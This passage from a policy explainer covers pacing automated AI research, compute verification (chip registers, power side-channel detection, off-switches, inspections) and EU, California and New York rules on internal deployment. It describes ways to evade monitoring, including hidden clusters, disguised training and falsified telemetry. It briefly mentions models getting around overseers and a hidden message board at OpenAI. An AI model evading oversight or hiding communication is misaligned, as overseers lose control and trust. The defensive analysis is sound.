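The risk estimates would be the weak point. METR's risk report on four companies, which AI Futures cites as an existing example of such an assessment, contains no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would also put heavy pressure on assessors, and an assessment of near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund safety research that might take years to produce results. Until assessors have a record of reliable estimates, it seems better to use the estimates to decide where to look more closely than to let companies train up to a limit.

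### Thresholds first

AI Futures would begin aggressive pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree on whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all support trying a moderate version now so that the government can learn how to do it.

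IFP proposes that the government first work out which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would then draft guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would set risk thresholds and the amount of human oversight required, and include a plan for moving researchers and compute to other work without ruining the companies.

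If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to shift resources from the dangerous research to other work. Some would go towards wider use of AI, through more capacity for customers and new applications. The rest would go towards making models safer or preparing society for them, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. IFP does not think current automation justifies such a shift. It thinks even a paced version of automated research could improve AI much faster than today, as long as leaps like the one Anthropic made with Claude Mythos did not come every day.

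To limit regret if the danger turns out to be small, IFP judges policies by five criteria. They should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, even if automated research never becomes a serious risk;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
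- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

AI Futures' options meet these criteria to different degrees. Minimum shares of compute protect the spread of existing AI, because most of the compute goes to customers, but they would be expensive if the danger never materialised. The nine-month rule would be less expensive. A risk ceiling targets serious harm most directly, but it is the easiest to misuse because it depends on assessors' judgement.

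IFP's approach avoids restricting companies on weak evidence, but it could easily be too slow. Experts would have to agree on thresholds that companies have not yet defined convincingly, and the government would then have to notice when a company crossed one. Combining the two plans seems sensible. The government could require companies to commit a small, published allocation to safety now, which would be useful even if research never accelerated, and prepare the stricter rules while CAISI worked on thresholds.

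### Paying companies to change direction

A government can also make safer work more attractive without forbidding anything. With a 30% tax credit, for example, $100 million of safety research would cost a company $70 million. But a company that had already planned the research would collect $30 million without doing any extra research. A credit that covered only spending above the previous year's level would waste less money. The tax authority would still have to decide what counts as safety research, so it might do well to adopt AI Futures' rule that the work must be public.

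Compute grants can support specific projects. IFP suggests that CAISI sign contracts with frontier companies, which could include subsidised compute for their alignment teams. AI Futures would let companies meet part of their safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofit researchers, who have less reason to turn the results into a better product.

Prizes work best when judges can easily tell whether someone has succeeded. IFP proposes that philanthropists fund prize competitions for technology that can verify what AI developers are doing. A prize for "making AI safe" would be much harder to award, because a method might work on today's models and fail on later ones.

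Public money alone is unlikely to redirect the leading companies. IFP wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, almost a thousand times as much, when it went public in November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post hostile to Amodei's plan. Subsidies could do more for academics and nonprofits, who often lack the compute to study large models.

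Companies can redirect staff fairly quickly if they choose to. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in 2026, and Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will follow, including some who led capabilities work.

### Would rivals abroad catch up?

If US companies slowed down, Chinese ones might overtake them. AI Futures estimates that the US is about four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted completely, because Chinese companies now benefit from US progress. They use US algorithms and train their models on the outputs of US models, a technique called distillation.

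The lead may be smaller than that. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model Moonshot AI released in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. A similar score does not prove the model is equally good at AI research, particularly if its makers used distillation, but it is a reason not to plan on a full year.

AI Futures replies that the US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The US would have to notice in time, and IFP wants US intelligence agencies to watch Chinese AI development much more closely. AI Futures also argues that racing may not keep the US ahead, because US companies cannot yet protect their models against foreign intelligence services, and China could steal a powerful model soon after it was built. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the US might end up with a larger lead.

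On these estimates, the US could gain about a year by acting alone. An agreement with China could gain years or even decades, but a large amount of unused compute might build up in the meantime. If the agreement collapsed, both countries could use all of it at once, and progress might be faster than if they had never slowed down.

Neither the US nor China seems eager to adopt Amodei's September proposal. Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's reaction reflects a tension in the plan, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In the US, the new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances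 of a law, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, but Trump could veto it.

### Could a government favour one company?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects leading companies to write rules that only firms with large legal teams can follow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has likewise said that AI companies should police themselves without forming a cartel.

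How easily officials could favour or punish particular companies depends on the rule. If every company must use 70% of its compute for customers, officials cannot easily demand 90% from one they dislike. They could take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the compute records would still show it. With a risk ceiling, an official could pressure assessors to rate a disfavoured company above the ceiling, at 1.2%, and a friendly one below it, at 0.8%, and nobody could prove that the estimates were biased. Using several assessors, and weighting their estimates the same way for every company, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

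Others suspect Amodei of wanting the government to hold back Anthropic's rivals. A uniform 60-to-90-day wait would not directly change which company is ahead, since each would wait equally long after finishing a model. But it would make it harder for the leader to extend its lead by using its best model to develop the next one, which would help any company slightly behind. This could be good for competition and safety, whether or not it also suits Anthropic.

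### The case for not slowing down

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If more capable AI would help cure diseases, a year's delay could mean that many people die who would otherwise have lived.

AI Futures and IFP reply that existing models could do much more good if more people used them, and that companies could use the compute freed by a slowdown to serve those people. This is only partly convincing, because extra compute might help a hospital that cannot afford enough AI today but not a patient whose cure depends on a model that nobody has built yet. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of a disaster that would also destroy those benefits.

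Some experts doubt that AI progress is accelerating. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't "really see the cause for concern". He expects progress to continue, though it may or may not speed up, and thinks the growing share of code written by AI mainly shows that AI is a useful tool. If he is right, a strict limit on compute would needlessly hold back useful research. Rules that take effect only at a threshold, or that restrict only the use of the newest models in AI research, would do much less damage.

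Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thinks research itself is unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could give society more time to prepare for a model that criminals might misuse, but it would not slow automated research, which can run on unreleased models.

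## How could a slowdown be checked through chips, data centres and inspections?

A government that limits AI research at home can demand companies' records and send auditors to check them. But if rivals such as the US and China agreed to slow down, neither could trust the other's records, and each would want its own evidence that the other had no secret training run under way. Most proposals for verification (confirming that another party is keeping to a rule) rely on computer chips for that evidence.

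### Why governments would watch chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments could monitor such a narrow supply chain fairly easily, and that a country would struggle to copy it in secret. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

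But AI progress also depends on software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as software improves. A limit on compute therefore becomes less effective every year unless someone lowers it or software research stops too. Software research is hard to detect because researchers test many ideas on small models, and these experiments look like any other small computing job.

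Research agents make verification harder because the chips perform inference when an agent writes code or plans an experiment, just as they do when a chatbot answers a customer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that existing models aren't doing dangerous research. In 2025 they could largely set this problem aside, because models didn't seem capable enough to contribute much. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D, by the company's own measure, so a new agreement would probably have to cover inference as well as training.

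### How long a hidden cluster would need

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs). It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training of an existing model, and require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model.

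Countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed that limit by accident, but a small company easily could.

Suppose a group hides a cluster of exactly 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored. At low numerical precision, each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that. The time needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP is then:

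10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest run that needs approval | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Smallest banned run on an existing model | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Smallest banned run on a new model | 10^24 | 2 years |

Two years is long enough to discourage most people. The 73 days are more worrying, because a group could download a published model and retrain it heavily in that time. It could also run about 50 experiments a year just below the approval threshold and use the results to make later training more efficient.

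Better software would shorten all of these times. The next table shows how long the same 16 chips would need to match what a 10^24 run achieves today if software improves threefold a year, or tenfold, which IFP considers possible.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2 years | 8 months | 81 days | 27 days |
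| Tenfold | 2 years | 73 days | 7 days | 18 hours |

If software kept improving at either rate, the clusters inspectors needed to find would soon be too small to detect. The draft therefore bans research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. However, as research agents do more of the work, a secret project needs fewer people, which leaves fewer who might reveal it.

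### Six sources of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a country declares is genuine and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification for these tasks.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
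|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip has run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A copy of the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Measurements, such as power use, to compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
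| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Each of the six layers could in principle verify compliance alone, and together they would be much harder to evade. If each had a 40% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, together they would have a 95% chance of catching it. In practice some failures would be related, since a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

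Governments could, with little preparation, set up the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The scheme is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would not reliably catch a cluster of 16 chips.

### Finding the chips

A chip register lists who owns each chip and where it is. Under MIRI's draft, countries would submit a register of their larger clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. New chips are fairly easy to record as they leave the factory, but existing ones are harder. Scher and colleagues suggest that officials trace them through sales records and interviews with technicians who know how data centres are built, and call in the police if they suspect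 someone is hiding chips.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips will get harder to track as they spread to many small owners. It recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips in large data centres instead. This would also give the owners of those data centres more power over their smaller customers.

A location check can confirm that a registered chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

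*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software versions of this check as feasible in the near term, and hardware versions with strong protection against tampering as still needing research. The check would fail if someone extracted the secret key and moved it to a decoy near the server.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A location check would have correctly placed those chips in Thailand.

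Cloud providers could help by reporting how much compute each customer uses. They would calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. For example, a customer that runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed uses about 10^24 FLOP, enough to reach MIRI's limit. If the customer divided the work equally among ten providers, each would see only a tenth of it, so the providers would have to share their figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests reports twice a year, which might reveal a month-long run only after it had finished.

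Governments can find large data centres without anyone's cooperation. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Electricity use explains much of the difference. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need roughly 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sixteen chips need about 20 kilowatts, which is unremarkable for an office or workshop.

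### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what the chips are running. Training repeats the same sequence of calculations many thousands of times, so a chip's power use rises and falls in a recognisable pattern.

Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe outside a single Nvidia H200 chip to identify what the chip was running. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The step in which training updates a model's weights was particularly easy to recognise.

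A 3% error rate is impressive for one chip but would cause trouble across many. If inspectors took one reading from each of 10,000 chips and 3% of the readings were wrong, they could have 300 false alarms to investigate. Repeated readings would help, unless the same unusual program caused the same mistake every time.

A cheat would also try to disguise the training. Gargiulo tested four disguises, and cautions that they are not a comprehensive test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used a broader set. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 imitated inference or ordinary computing. Its method relies on readings the chips already provide, so it needs no new equipment and doesn't slow the work. But those readings pass through software on the owner's machines, so a government determined to cheat could try to falsify them.

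Inspectors could instead check whether each chip is doing the work its owner claims. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a chip matches recordings of the declared work. The researchers also recorded cases where short bursts of training were hidden within declared inference.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be much simpler to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that searches a site's total power use for the repeating pattern of training and tracks that pattern as it drifts. The paper also calculates what it would cost an operator to hide the pattern. The study used simulated data centres, so the detector still needs to be tested on real ones.

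None of these methods shows who the inference is for. A thousand research agents designing the next model could look much like a thousand customers asking for help with their code. AI Futures proposes a minimum share of compute for customers, but to enforce it, inspectors would need billing records or access to the work being done.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the declared computations on hardware they trust. If a company claims that a model produced a certain answer, running the same model on the same input should produce that answer again.

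Small rounding differences make this harder. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up huge quantities of numbers, and the order can depend on how busy the system is.

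A cheat could exploit this uncertainty by blaming a false record on rounding, or by hiding messages in the variations. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the problem largely disappears if the inspector uses the same type of chip and the same software, set to add numbers in a fixed order. But companies use many types of chip and their own software, so inspectors would often have to judge whether a difference was small enough to be innocent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a program that reproduces every rounding step of an AI chip on an ordinary processor, which is meant to remove the need for that judgement.

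As with comprehension audits, a random sample can easily miss a rare problem. If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who repeat the computations behind 1,000 randomly chosen records have only a 63% chance of finding a false one.

Rerunning declared jobs also can't reveal undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues propose adding up the compute that the declared jobs needed and comparing the total with what the sensors measured. If the declared jobs account for 60 units of compute and the sensors indicate 95, the owner has to explain the other 35. The owner could blame inefficient software, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how much compute each job should take.

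*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another way to catch undeclared work in a known data centre. Inspectors would record short digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving the building, without reading the data. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints, which would be very hard to do with records invented afterwards. The method would not help find hidden data centres.

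### Limiting or stopping the chips

Governments could make forbidden training physically difficult instead of watching for it. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Scher and colleagues point out that slow network cables could therefore allow a data centre to run models for customers but prevent it from training large ones. Inspectors could install these cables today and check that nobody had replaced them.

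Newer training methods weaken this approach because they let distant groups of chips exchange data much less often. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that these methods are less efficient and need more chips in total, which makes it harder to evade a good chip register. Slow cables also do little to stop research agents, because they run on inference.

A stricter design would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a licence that works only for that number. If no licence arrives in time, the circuit blocks the calculations around it. Even a hidden chip with no internet connection would stop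 working without a new licence.

No current chip has these circuits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that many existing chip types also lack the firmware needed to add renewable licences through an upgrade. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier estimate, expect that on-chip controls secure enough to use against a rival state would take two to five years to develop. They are optimistic that engineers could retrofit older chips with such controls in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Any chips that engineers could not upgrade would remain a gap in enforcement until they stopped working. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would combine renewable licences with chip registers, export controls and built-in limits on compute to create a global "Compute Pause Button".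 They admit that the hardware parts are not ready.

Whoever controlled the licences could also shut down another country's hospitals or banks if those ran on the same chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would make abuse less likely, but one party could then block a shutdown in an emergency.

A data centre's operator can already pause particular jobs without new hardware, because it runs the software that assigns chips to them. It could suspend one company's training run and leave a hospital's system running. But the operator has to know which job to stop, and a cloud customer may have good reasons to keep the contents of its jobs private. The customer could also restart the run with another provider. An AI company that operates its own data centre would be enforcing the pause on itself, so an inspector would have to confirm that the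 job had stopped.

### What two rivals could agree to

MIRI's draft would put the US and China in charge of a council that could later admit other countries. The council would act only by consensus, and a technical body would manage the details. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP could start. The technical body could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if a model showed worrying abilities. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

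The technical body could tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and eventually with action to disrupt a dangerous project.

These powers would be easy to misuse. An inspector could block a rival's medical model for commercial reasons, although the rival's inspectors could then do the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and the US lead, and would risk leaking secrets. They think that a halt might have to last for decades and that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to accept it.

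A less drastic agreement would be easier to accept but harder to check. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a data centre is switched off. But to enforce a nine-month wait before a model does AI research, they would have to know which model was running and what it was working on. IFP worries that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because only crude limits would be enforceable.

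MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for a halt. All of them need substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing. Most also depend on technology that is far from ready.

### Inspectors now, or new hardware first?

Many people conclude that a deal with China has to wait for better verification technology. Neither side would want foreign inspectors to see its trade secrets, so the checks would have to protect those secrets. Current tools for such checks are not robust enough against a government, which could extract secret keys from chips or use lasers to change the data inside them.

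Choussat and Khoja reject this conclusion in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine the hardware and read internal messages, code and records of every job, but they could not change anything. They could use AI to search the records for violations.

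Inspectors could enforce rules that sensors cannot. For example, they could look at the jobs using the most compute and ask whether each one was meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long research agents work without supervision, and check that only people start training runs. Choussat and Khoja compare these inspections to those at the end of the Cold War, when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads.

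They argue that inspections would put trade secrets at little extra risk because a determined government can already steal them. Employees move between companies and talk, and spies can bribe or threaten insiders. This seems too optimistic. A spy has to find each secret and risks getting caught, while an inspector with access to all the code would see most of them in a few weeks. Inspectors' access could also help a government steal model weights, which would let it skip years of work.

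To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then check satellite images and electricity use. This should work well for finding a project large enough to train a frontier model, but less well for finding a small team of researchers and AI agents testing ideas, a weakness that matters more as software improves.

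Experience with audits suggests that access alone would not be enough to verify a slowdown. Anthropic gave METR roughly the access of an employee but still withheld its model architecture, even though METR is neither a competitor nor a foreign government. Judging whether an experiment will make AI more capable is also much harder than counting warheads.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the best technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them. Scher and colleagues' later draft likewise starts with inspectors and allows more remote monitoring as the technology matures. Choussat and Khoja also expect governments to use a slowdown to develop better verification.

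The disagreement is about whether governments would accept such intrusive inspections. They might if a disaster frightened both governments, and waiting for perfect hardware would then waste time. Without a disaster, they may only consider verification that uses privacy-protecting technology. It therefore seems sensible to train inspectors and develop the hardware at the same time.

### Building the tools and starting the talks

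IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and no organisation is responsible for having it ready in time. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, in which CAISI would work with AI companies, chip designers and philanthropists. The consortium would decide what governments need to verify, pay for research and provide hardware for testing. Few university researchers could afford that hardware themselves, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

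IFP also wants a competition in which teams receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This would be a much better test than asking inventors to attack their own designs, because the teams, like a real government, would have a strong incentive to find weaknesses.

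The consortium would then coordinate building a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. The centre would run realistic AI workloads at a reasonable cost while intelligence agencies and other experts tried to defeat the checks. IFP expects the design to need several pilots before it works. One promising component is an AI inspector that both sides trust to read confidential records, report only whether someone broke the agreement, and then erase its memory. But getting rivals to trust the same AI system could be as hard as getting them to trust human inspectors.

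On 25 September 2026 the US announced a regular dialogue with China alongside the incident hotline, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. IFP recommends that the two countries use the dialogue to develop shared guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools they would accept. They would also have to decide whether to inspect each other or appoint a third party. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent in Seoul in 2024, when both signed a set of safety commitments.

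By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had a forum where they could discuss verification, but no public agreement to limit AI research or admit each other's inspectors. Other countries would eventually have to join the talks, because American and Chinese companies both use large numbers of chips abroad.

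## Which laws can already force disclosure or a halt?

Without an international agreement, a compulsory halt depends on the laws of individual governments. Most laws on AI borrow from product regulation, where a company's duties begin when it puts something on the market. But AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company could also choose never to release a model.

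*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. All four left some doubt about when internal use triggers a duty. They were also poorly suited to models that change constantly, since a company can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools between assessments. Regulators mostly have to rely on what companies tell them, because an internal model has no customers or outside researchers to report problems.

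| Law or agreement | Does it reach models used only internally? | What companies must report | Who can order a stop | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Arguably, if staff in the EU use the model or its output | Development of the most advanced models, risk documents, serious incidents | The European Commission, mainly by restricting sales | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
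| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms are undefined | Quarterly risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with a link to New York | The same summaries, incidents within 72 hours, registration | Nobody | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing by law | Nobody | None |

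### Does the EU AI Act cover a private research agent?

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company uses internally, but finds a fairly strong case that it does. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use. An AI system here means a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act.

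On this reading, the Act applies if a Californian company gives a new research agent to engineers in its Paris office, even though the company built the agent in California and doesn't sell it. The Act may also apply if the agent runs only in California but the Paris staff use its results, because another provision covers systems whose output people use in the EU. If the company keeps both the agent and its results out of the EU, the Act probably doesn't apply.

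The main duties for frontier developers concern general-purpose models and begin when a company places a model on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages at the front), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This could weaken a company's argument that it has never marketed its internal model, because a model has to be built into a system before it can work as a research agent that runs code and launches experiments.

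The same recital exempts some models used for purely internal processes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists three conditions: the processes are not essential to a product or service provided to others, they do not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the exemption is unlikely to help a frontier developer.

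A developer might have more success arguing that its agent does research. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service. This second exemption could cover training a new agent, but would end when the agent started work.

Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law to work out what counts as scientific research. That law separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research meant to improve a product or its manufacture. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would count as scientific research. An agent that helps a company use its chips more efficiently would count as product research, and the Act would cover it.

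The analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, so a project's size does not determine whether it counts as research. Purpose is also hard to establish, because an agent might discover a general learning method that its developer later uses in every product. Even so, the exemption requires research to be the "sole" purpose, which makes it a weak defence for an agent that routinely helps to build commercial models.

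### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission therefore has some warning before a release and can then request information or test the model.

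The tests could go deeper than the embedded audits at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for model weights, source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. If outside experts run the tests, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, so Faculty, which Anthropic pays as an evaluator, might struggle to qualify.

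Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission may fine it under Article 101.

These powers concern the market, and neither article mentions stopping a training run or taking a model away from the company's own researchers. The Commission can also request "mitigation measures" if its tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission could argue that these measures include suspending internal use, though a company would probably contest that. A ban on sales alone could speed up automated research, because the company would keep its best model and could move compute from customers to research.

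In an urgent case, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that appears to show a breach of the Act. The Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule.

Most of the leading developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to meet the Act's requirements. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. But they set the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, so this commitment is close to the companies' existing promises to halt.

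The code's reporting rules are more useful. A developer must describe how it has used a model to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with other AI systems. Kwon and Casper point out that these detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, they expect regulators to see mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

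If internal use counts as placing on the market, the detailed reports may be due for internal models too. Whether it counts depends on one recital, which can guide a court's interpretation but cannot override the Act's articles.

The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions with a developer and to use enforcement if those are not enough. It also needs enough staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

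### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both mention internal use. The largest frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must review these assessments when they decide to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

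Neither law defines "extensively", and a company's use of a model might become extensive gradually, without any one decision. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it daily on the company's own code and giving it new tools. By March the model could be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one internal model every six weeks, a company could finish two new models between summaries.

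The summaries also leave out the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let the state verify them independently. The summaries would be more useful if officials could ask for the evidence behind a particular claim or send an auditor to examine it.

Incident reports are due sooner. A company that discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July would have to report it by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But like other rules based on incidents, these would probably not cover early signs such as the hidden message board at OpenAI.

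Employees might raise the alarm earlier. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates on the investigation. But its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the message board while fixing a crashed server might not qualify. RAISE has no equivalent protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

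RAISE has a register, which SB 53 lacks. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. New York will therefore know which companies to question but not which internal models they have.

Neither law gives an official the power to stop a training run, and the penalties are small for a leading company. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

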